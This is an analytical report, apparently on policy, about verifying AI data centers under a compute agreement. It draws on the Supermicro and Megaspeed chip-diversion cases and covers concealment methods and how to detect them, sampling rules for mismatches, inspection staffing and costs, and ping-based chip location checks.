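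The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarizes a New York indictment. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers from an American manufacturer between 2024 and 2025, claiming to be their final user, then had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. They allege that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The press has identified the manufacturer as Supermicro. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

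The manufacturer's compliance team audited the buyer in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of dummy servers that looked real but didn't work. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports an allegation that, during another inspection, a company auditor who should have been on site was elsewhere, being entertained at the buyer's expense.

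The Commerce Department planned its own check for December 2025, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Before the inspector came, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, added serial-number stickers and put them back in the manufacturer's boxes. The inspector never saw the real servers, which were already in China.

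Checking the labels on boxes shows only that the right labels are in the right warehouse. If every server there is a dummy, inspectors need to choose, open and switch on only one to expose the fraud. But the warehouse may not have enough power to run an AI server, so they might have to take the one they chose elsewhere to test it. Repeating the label check on a second visit adds almost no information, as the alleged reuse of the August dummies in December suggests.

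The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement what first raised suspicion. The evidence it described included surveillance footage of Sun and the other broker preparing the dummies, and encrypted messages in which the defendants discussed quantities, destinations in China and how to hide the scheme.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the court moved Liaw's trial from November to March 2027 after Supermicro received a subpoena that might matter to the defense. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. The allegations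 against Liaw and Chang remain unproven.

In a related case, Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal server exports to China. They include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

### Missing chips in the Megaspeed case

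According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The departments did not disclose in the statement what the inspection had found.

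Senator Cotton's office (2025) summarized a press investigation that described near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and a Malaysian data center where US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes. Boxed chips are hard to verify because they draw no power, give off no heat and can't respond to a challenge.

Nvidia also visited Megaspeed's data centers, where its staff reportedly saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200. Megaspeed had imported far more. In a 2025 statement to CNBC, which CryptoRank quotes, Nvidia said it had visited several sites "yet again" and confirmed that Megaspeed was running "a small commercial cloud". Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the GPUs.

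A tour can show that a customer has a real business. To find out whether all its chips are there, someone has to compare the number seen with the number delivered. In this case the comparison with import records revealed the gap, but it did not prove smuggling, since the unseen chips could have been in storage or in buildings the staff had not visited.

An inspecting body could not accept "substantially all" as an answer. If the phrase meant 99 percent at the example site, 14 racks' worth of accelerators would still be missing. If staff located the chips over several months, they could also have counted some twice. Inspectors would want each serial number with the place and date of its check, preferably with all sites checked at about the same time.

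More evidence appeared in November 2026, when *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia hardware after Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company. If Nvidia did stop, the chips presumably came through other sellers, and a check of Nvidia's direct sales to Megaspeed would have missed them.

Bloomberg also reported that a Blackwell rack was at a Shanghai data center linked to Huang. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company called Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a $14 million loan. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Bloomberg traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte, which said the rack was a licensed sample shipped to Malaysia in late 2025. Voltgrid News'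 *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed how the rack got from Malaysia to China.

So Gigabyte may have described its own shipment truthfully without resolving the discrepancy. A chip registry would have to cover samples and demonstration units too. A random check can also easily miss a single rack. If an operator replaced one of the example site's 1,400 racks with a dummy, a random check of 300 accelerators would have only a 19 percent chance of including any of that rack's 72.

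On November 23 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which cuts the company off from American semiconductors (Revell 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The department also listed six other companies. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim to have proved that diversion had occurred. Bot Mutiny also found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

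Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). Singapore is continuing its own investigation (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

### How an operator could conceal a violation

The table lists the main ways to hide a violation at a declared site, the check most likely to expose each one, and an honest situation that could look similar.

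| Concealment | Check that tends to expose it | Honest situation that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted hardware | Running randomly chosen servers with no network, and asking each chip for its signed response | A repairer returned a different server |
| Chips moved before a visit | Serial numbers tied to exact places, checked at several sites at once, with cameras on the doors | A technician moved a server and forgot to log it |
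| Undeclared rooms | Measuring the building against its plan, and comparing incoming power with the declared racks | The floor plan is out of date |
| Paused or relabeled jobs | Meters or network taps that record between visits, and reruns of randomly chosen jobs | A customer gave a job a misleading name |
| Edited records | Copies held by other firms, and fingerprints of the records lodged in advance | A software crash destroyed part of a log |
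| Delayed entry | Inspectors or cameras at every exit from the moment of the request | A fire alarm or a coolant leak |

Every kind of concealment requires people who could later talk to investigators. The scheme that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case involved brokers, executives at the buyer and a logistics company that repacked the servers. Patel notes that a guilty plea like Sun's often produces a cooperating witness. A state could keep its staff quieter than a smuggling ring could, but moving 140 racks would still involve drivers, electricians and technicians.

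### Telling fraud from error

Inspectors need an estimate of how many honest mistakes to expect. The earlier sampling calculations assumed that an up-to-date log has no errors, but technicians will make some. At the example site, inspectors would open 298 servers to catch the emptying of 1 percent of the site's servers. If one log entry in a thousand is wrong, they would have a 26 percent chance of finding at least one innocent mismatch in that sample.

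The table compares four rules for deciding when to start a formal investigation. It leaves out the cheating operator's own clerical errors, and the last column is based on inspectors visiting 100 honest sites of this size every month.

| Rule | Honest sites flagged | Sites missing 1 percent flagged | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mismatch | 26% | 95% | about 310 |
| Two mismatches | 4% | 80% | about 44 |
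| Three mismatches | 0.4% | 57% | about 4 |
| One mismatch, then three more among another 600 servers | 0.6% | 89% | about 7 |

The two-stage rule in the last row is clearly better than the others. It catches nearly as many thefts as the strictest rule, with about a fortieth of the false alarms, but inspectors have to open another 600 servers at about a quarter of honest sites. The parties could measure the real error rate in trial inspections before the agreement takes effect and check it again every year. An operator might keep a sloppy log during the trials to make later gaps look normal, so the agreement should also set a maximum error rate.

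The pattern of mismatches can be as informative as their number. If a technician logs a server in the wrong rack, that rack will have one server too few and another will have one too many, so honest mistakes should produce surpluses as well as shortages. If the two were equally likely, the chance that eight honest mismatches would all be shortages would be 1 in 256. Mismatches that all began on the same date may come from a software update, which inspectors can confirm with the update's records.

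The best way to check for an honest mistake is to ask the operator to produce the chip. If the log was wrong by mistake, the server still exists, and its accelerators can respond with the keys in the declaration. Inspectors then don't need to know why the log was wrong. A wrong serial number can be a typing error, but some findings, such as a nonworking copy of a server with the real server's label attached, have no plausible innocent explanation.

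### Steps for resolving a discrepancy

In the earlier count at the example site, the books showed 25,410 servers and inspectors found 25,408. An agreement could set out in advance what happens next:

1. On the same day, the operator searches for the two servers. Inspectors keep watching the exits and save the camera footage, and both sides sign a description of the mismatch.
2. Within three days, the operator hands over the history of those two serial numbers, including repair tickets and delivery notes.
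3. Within two weeks, inspectors compare these papers with the repairer's and carrier's own copies. If the papers place the servers in a workshop, inspectors go there and ask the accelerators for signed responses.
4. Within a month, if the servers are still missing, inspectors recount the hall they came from and interview the staff who were on duty.
5. The inspecting body records the discrepancy as explained, unexplained or a violation, and reports it to the parties.

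The operator reveals a little more at each step. If the servers turn out to be in the wrong storeroom, the operator has disclosed almost nothing. Without an agreed order of steps, inspectors might ask for every record at once, and the operator might refuse to hand over any.

A one-month deadline is reasonable for two missing servers. Their eight accelerators would need about four years to reach even 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 percent of peak speed, the figure used in the chip-hour accounts. But 140 missing racks would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day and 10²⁶ in about 115 days. Deadlines should therefore be shorter when more chips are missing. Under the 10²⁴ limit, no investigation would be fast enough, so the agreement would need an immediate measure, such as halting all training at the site until the racks are found.

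Follow-up visits should come without warning and use a different test. If the first team read labels, the next should run the servers. Visiting the operator's other sites at the same time also makes sense, because the missing chips may be there.

### When refusal counts as a finding

An operator with something to hide may prefer to argue about access rather than be inspected. If refusing entry has no consequences, it will usually be the safest choice for an operator that is cheating. But if every delay counts as a violation, inspectors could accuse an operator of a violation for keeping them out of a hall during a fire.

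The US Commerce Department can place export restrictions on a party without showing that it diverted anything. Kurland (2024), a department official, told the Senate that the Unverified List names parties whose legitimacy officials could not confirm during a check. These parties can no longer use some license exceptions, and transactions with them require more record-keeping.

Axelrod (2023), another Commerce official, told Congress that a foreign government has 60 days to enable a requested check, after which the department may put the unchecked company on the Unverified List. If the government delays for another 60 days, the company can end up on the Entity List. The policy can therefore punish an honest buyer for its government's delay. A treaty could be fairer, because the state itself would have promised access and would be held responsible for refusing it.

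The two periods would also have to be much shorter, because together they last 120 days, slightly longer than 140 racks would need for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

For a data center, the agreement could distinguish delays that preserve the evidence from those that don't. If coolant leaks in one hall, the operator can let inspectors guard its doors and read its power meter until the hall is safe. Nobody could remove racks during that wait, although the operator could still pause a job. If the operator keeps inspectors outside the gate and offers no such substitute, the delay should count as a refusal after a few hours.

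If a site refuses access to an area, the inspecting body could treat every chip there as unaccounted for. One hall at the example site holds 25,200 accelerators, which could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 46 days. The other parties would then know how large a run the chips in that area could support, without having to prove what happened inside.

Nuclear safeguards work in a similar way. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, its board can report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency cannot verify that the state has not diverted nuclear material. The agency doesn't have to find the missing material. Inspectors asked to see two sites in North Korea because its plutonium declaration did not match their measurements. North Korea refused, and the board reported it to the Council in 1993.

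### False alarms and easy excuses

At 310 false alarms a year, governments would soon stop reading the reports and could miss a real theft. A hostile inspector might also invent a discrepancy to get a site's customer records or staff names, since each step of an investigation reveals more about the site. Signed descriptions, duplicate photographs and a joint draw of the servers would make that harder. The inspecting body could also limit each request to records of the chips or jobs in dispute.

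A wrong accusation can harm a company even without a conviction. The U.S. Commerce Department added Alibaba's subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions to the Entity List along with Megaspeed. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted restricted chips and says it will use every legal avenue to protect its reputation. The department could list the companies without prior notice because it was applying domestic law. Rival states would probably not give each other that power, so a treaty would need an agreed standard of evidence and a way for the accused state to respond.

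Small discrepancies can add up if inspectors excuse each one separately. If an agreement ignored gaps of up to 0.1 percent, the operator of the example site could remove 25 servers, with 100 accelerators, between monthly visits. If inspectors compared each count only with the previous one, the operator could remove 1,200 accelerators in a year, almost 17 racks, without ever exceeding the tolerance. Inspectors should therefore carry every unexplained gap forward and judge the running total. They should also track "lost" logs across visits, because a software crash before every visit would be suspicious even though a single crash is ordinary.

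It may also be unclear who is responsible. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that a co-founder and a manager deceived their company's compliance team. A data center's staff could likewise deceive its owner, and a company could deceive its state. Inspectors may never learn who gave the order, but they can still require the state to find the missing chips, prove their destruction or accept a lower limit on its remaining computing power. Punishing deliberate cheating would require stronger evidence, such as messages, footage or witnesses.

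## What it would cost to inspect the world's AI data centers

The cost of a worldwide inspection system depends on how many sites it covers, how often inspectors visit them and how much work each visit takes. Negotiators would control the number of sites by setting a minimum size for data centers that receive routine visits.

### How many sites there are

Nobody has a complete list of AI data centers. Epoch AI compiles one of the best public lists from satellite images and permits. In late 2026 it covered 96 sites. Their computing equipment had a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts (GW), an average of 157 megawatts (MW) per site, and the five largest sites accounted for about a quarter of that capacity.

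Epoch AI's list of AI data centers leaves out most small sites. It generally includes a site if its computing load is expected to reach about 100 MW when complete, with a lower limit outside the United States. Epoch AI warns that smaller sites are harder to find. In September 2026, the list had 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

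If the 96 sites hold a little under half of the world's AI capacity, the total is about 32 GW, and 17 GW is at other sites. A rough estimate assumes that 4 GW of this is in large sites averaging 150 MW, 10 GW in medium sites averaging 30 MW and 3 GW in small sites averaging 3 MW. That would mean about 27 more large sites, 330 medium ones and 1,000 small ones. The table adds these to Epoch AI's list, including listed sites still under construction. It also shows how long a site exactly at each limit would need for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the example site's chips running at 40 percent of peak speed.

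| Size limit | Sites at or above it | Share of AI capacity covered | Accelerators at a site of this size | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | about 120 | 60% | 55,000 | 3 weeks |
| 10 MW | about 450 | 90% | 5,500 | 7 months |
| 1 MW | about 1,450 | nearly all | 550 | almost 6 years |

The way this estimate divides the 17 GW is a guess. If the medium sites averaged 15 MW instead of 30, there would be nearly 800 sites above 10 MW.

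Older counts are not much help because they include data centers of every kind. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, estimated that the world had about 500 data centers above 10 MW, with a likely range of 335 to 1,325, and 110 to 225 above 100 MW. Their count included data centers for banking and video streaming, and they thought that only a small fraction held large AI clusters. Their 500 is close to the 450 above only by coincidence. Newer counts of all data centers have the same problem. TechnologyChecker's *Data Center Market Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) lists 4,184 in the United States and 369 in China, but most of them probably contain few accelerators.

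### Where to draw the line

Lowering the inspection threshold from 100 MW to 10 MW would almost quadruple the number of sites and raise coverage from 60 to 90 percent of AI capacity. Lowering it to 1 MW would triple the number of sites again to cover the remaining 10 percent.

For a training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, 10 MW looks like a sensible limit, because a smaller site would need more than seven months to complete a forbidden run. But an operator could link nine sites just below the limit and finish in about three weeks, which is another reason to count linked sites as one. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would need a much lower limit, since a 1 MW site could reach it in three weeks. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have states move their chips into declared sites. Its technical body would verify this at large data centers and coordinate each state's own oversight of smaller ones.

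*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a high limit, saying that inspections should cover only the largest clusters and be designed to protect trade secrets. It points out that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against adding verification to the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing such secrets. An agreement covering 120 sites would affect far fewer companies than one covering 1,450.

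A high limit would also spread inspections unevenly across countries. Most of the sites on Epoch AI's list are in the United States, including four of the five largest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American site. With a 100 MW limit, American operators would probably host many more inspections than Chinese ones, and the US government might ask for a lower limit to include more Chinese sites.

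### The price of one visit

The table estimates the labor for a three-day visit to the example site, where inspectors have to open servers in about 270 racks to detect a 1 percent shortfall.

| Task | Assumption | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Count racks and search rooms | 4 people for 8 hours | 32 |
| Open servers in 270 racks | 2 people, 20 minutes a rack | 180 |
| Check chips' identities | 2 people for 20 hours | 40 |
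| Check power, cooling and seals | 2 people for 12 hours | 24 |
| Watch two gates | 1 person at each for 72 hours | 144 |
| Review a month of job records | 4 people for 30 hours | 120 |
| Travel | 18 people for 16 hours | 288 |
| Prepare and write the report | | 72 |
| Total | | 900 |

If each inspector works ten hours a day on site, the visit takes a team of 18. Opening servers takes only a fifth of the hours. Inspectors could spread the sample over four visits, opening a quarter of the servers each time, but this would cut the work per visit by only 15 percent, since they would still have to travel, watch the gates and read the records.

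This estimate assumes that an inspector works 1,600 hours a year and costs $210,000, twice a typical salary of $105,000, to cover benefits and support. The labor then costs about $117,000. Flights and hotels at $4,000 a person add $72,000, and another $31,000 could pay for instruments, interpreters and occasional laboratory tests. The total is $220,000. Adding 50 percent for the chip registry, analysts and management brings it to $330,000.

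Smaller sites would be cheaper to inspect. A 30 MW site has about 230 racks, and inspectors looking for the same number of missing servers (252) would need to open only about 50 servers instead of 300. The estimate below therefore assumes half the hours and cost for a medium site, and 200 hours and $75,000 for a small one.

### A low and a high total

| Size limit | Four visits a year to each site | Twelve visits a year to each site |
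|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 480 visits, 270 inspectors, $160 million | 1,440 visits, 810 inspectors, $475 million |
| 10 MW | 1,800 visits, 640 inspectors, $375 million | 5,400 visits, 1,920 inspectors, $1.1 billion |
| 1 MW | 5,800 visits, 1,140 inspectors, $675 million | 17,400 visits, 3,420 inspectors, $2.0 billion |

Inspections would cost between $160 million a year, for quarterly visits to the largest sites, and $2.0 billion a year, for monthly visits to nearly all sites. Quarterly visits to the largest sites would be a reasonable check on whether declared chips are present, but would have a poor chance of finding a training run in progress. Detecting a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes roughly one random visit a year for every thousand accelerators, and the 120 largest sites would hold about 10.5 million accelerators if all their chips were like the example site's. Full visits at that rate, about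 10,000 a year, would cost $3.3 billion.

Permanent teams would be cheaper. Stationing 30 resident inspectors at each of the 120 sites would take 3,600 people and cost about $1.1 billion, with the same allowance for headquarters. Random visits could cost about the same if they were short and used teams of four who looked only for training.

The totals will rise as companies build more. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals for data centers above 100 MW in the first half of 2026. If all of them became AI sites, quarterly visits would cost another $110 million a year. Many proposed data centers are never built, though, and some of these may already be on Epoch AI's list.

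### What nuclear and chemical inspectors have

In 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 visits and other checks in the field across 191 states, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its field checks take much less labor than the visits described above. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency's inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, or fewer than five days per check. A team of 18 spending three days at the example site would use 54 inspector-days. Even the cheapest program in the table would need about 26,000 inspector-days on site a year, almost twice the IAEA's 2023 total.

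The IAEA's regular budget is also modest, probably between €375 million and €400 million for 2025. The EU said in a statement on the agency's accounts for that year that members had not paid €124.2 million, nearly a third of the budget. The budget covers work on nuclear power and safety as well as inspections. The low total for AI inspections would be well under half of the IAEA's budget, and the high total more than four times the budget.

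The unpaid contributions suggest that a new body funded by member states could also run short of money. The United States and China would probably be among its largest contributors and the main countries it inspects, and either could weaken inspections by paying late. The body could instead charge a yearly fee on each registered accelerator. If the world has 17.7 million accelerators of the example site's type, the fee would be about $9 under the low total and $115 under the high one. However, owners could avoid the fee by leaving chips out of the registry.

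The OPCW has about 100 international civil servants enforcing the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The smallest AI inspection program in the table would need nearly three times as many people. Quarterly visits to 120 data centers would require 480 inspections a year, whereas Scher and colleagues mention hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of START.

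### Paying people who know AI

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Fewer private employers compete for nuclear and chemical inspectors. The companies being inspected would often want to hire the AI inspectors, which would make it harder to recruit inspectors and keep them independent. The OPCW already loses experienced staff because it limits employment to seven years.

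A trained technician can do the work in most of the 900 hours, such as counting racks, reading serial numbers and watching a gate. AI expertise matters most in reviewing job records and rerunning declared work. If one inspector in ten were a specialist costing $1 million a year, the total budget would rise by only about 13 percent. An international organization's pay scale may be a bigger difficulty than the budget, since few governments would agree to pay an inspector several times as much as the head of the organization.

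Training would also cost more than at older inspectorates. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 procedures still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little. They expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so an AI inspectorate would have to keep revising its procedures and retraining its staff.

### What a visit costs the operator

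An operator loses computing time when inspectors open servers. If the example site were running one training job on all its chips, opening servers in ten batches and briefly disconnecting the network once in each of the four halls would cause 14 restarts of about ten minutes each. The restarts and the time the opened servers were off would add up to about 240,000 lost chip-hours.

The price of a chip-hour depends on what the operator could have done with it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025 and that its hardware cost $7 billion, or $35,000 a chip. Spread over four years, that is about $1 per chip-hour. At that price, the interruptions would cost $240,000. If the operator could rent out the chips for $3 an hour, the interruptions would cost $720,000, more than twice the price of the visit itself.

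Opening the 298 servers one at a time instead of in batches would raise the loss to about 5 million chip-hours, worth at least $5 million. If the site were serving customers instead of running one large job, only the opened servers would stop, and the loss would be about 5,000 chip-hours.

At $35,000 a chip, the example site's accelerators cost about $3.5 billion, and newer chips may well cost more. Monthly visits would cost the inspectorate about $4 million a year and the operator $3 million to $9 million a year in lost computing. Together, these annual costs are less than 0.4 percent of the hardware's price.

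Inspections are cheap compared with the industry's spending. According to TechnologyChecker, the four companies that build most of the world's new AI capacity spent $171 billion on capital investments in the June quarter of 2026, including $54.2 billion by Amazon, $44.9 billion by Alphabet and $41.0 billion by Microsoft. At that pace, the four companies spend the high inspection total of $2.0 billion in about a day and the low total in about two hours. The $171 billion covers more than chips, including buildings and Amazon's warehouses, but the cost of inspections would be small even compared with a tenth of it.

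Staffing is therefore a bigger obstacle than money. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible with current methods and names labor as its main limitation. Even with ample funding, hiring and clearing hundreds of inspectors whom rival states will accept could take years.

### Checks that nobody follows up

The Bureau of Industry and Security opened 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). There were about 9.3 million exports, so the Bureau opened roughly one verification for every 14,600. These exports were goods of all kinds, so the ratio does not measure how often officials check AI chips.

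The auditors found that 99 of the 642 cases were still open, some of them years later. Officers had never carried out 23 of the checks, which covered goods worth about $1.75 million. Most of the other 76 visits had taken place, but no one had closed the cases, and half had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had also failed to put buyers with bad or inconclusive results on a watch list. Managers learned about these problems from the auditors. One supervisor partly blamed the Bureau's case-tracking system, which cannot send reminders, so officials have to look through the cases one by one. The Bureau accepted the auditors' recommendations.

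An AI inspectorate would have to budget for following up mismatches. Under the two-stage rule, inspectors would open another 600 servers on about a quarter of visits to honest sites, which takes about 400 person-hours each time. Monthly visits to the 120 largest sites would lead to some 370 follow-ups a year, enough work for more than 90 additional inspectors.

### Checking locations from a distance

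Some of this work may not need visits. In ping-based location verification, a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which returns a signed response. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond through optical fiber, so a response that arrives two milliseconds after the signal was sent must come from within about 200 kilometers. An operator can delay the response but can't speed it up, so a distant chip can't appear close unless someone has extracted its signing key. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite positioning would not work as well, because its signals are easy to fake and too weak inside a data center.

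Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared this method with inspections. Tavenner interviewed one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). They first reviewed physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip electronically. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four requirements.

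The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling what inspections and ping-based checks would cost and how many diverted chips each would be expected to find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. CSET recommends ping-based checks as the main method, with inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

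The difference in price makes this result plausible. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That would pay for four visits to the example site, excluding headquarters costs. The software can also repeat the check every hour, while each additional visit adds the same cost again.

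The simulation measures success in smuggled chips, and Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A smuggled chip violates the rules by being in the wrong place, so if a chip that should be in Malaysia responds from much farther away, or stops responding, investigators get a lead at almost no cost.

The result does not show how an operator uses chips that are in the right place. If the example site devoted 140 of its racks to a forbidden training run, all 10,080 accelerators in them would still respond from the expected location, and ping-based checks would find no violations however much was spent on them. The checks would also miss chips that were never registered, since the system sends signals only to registered chips.

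Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that even for location, the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, so it cannot reliably tell nearby data centers apart. Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence software relies on signed reports that work only on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin GPUs. Inspectors would have to check older models in other ways. Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers.

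Under an AI agreement, ping-based checks could help inspectors decide where to go, and they could first visit sites whose chips had stopped responding. The checks would do less to shorten the visits themselves. Even if ping-based checks and signed responses replaced all the server openings and identity tests at the example site, inspectors would still need about 680 of the 900 hours to travel, watch the gates, search the rooms and review the job records.
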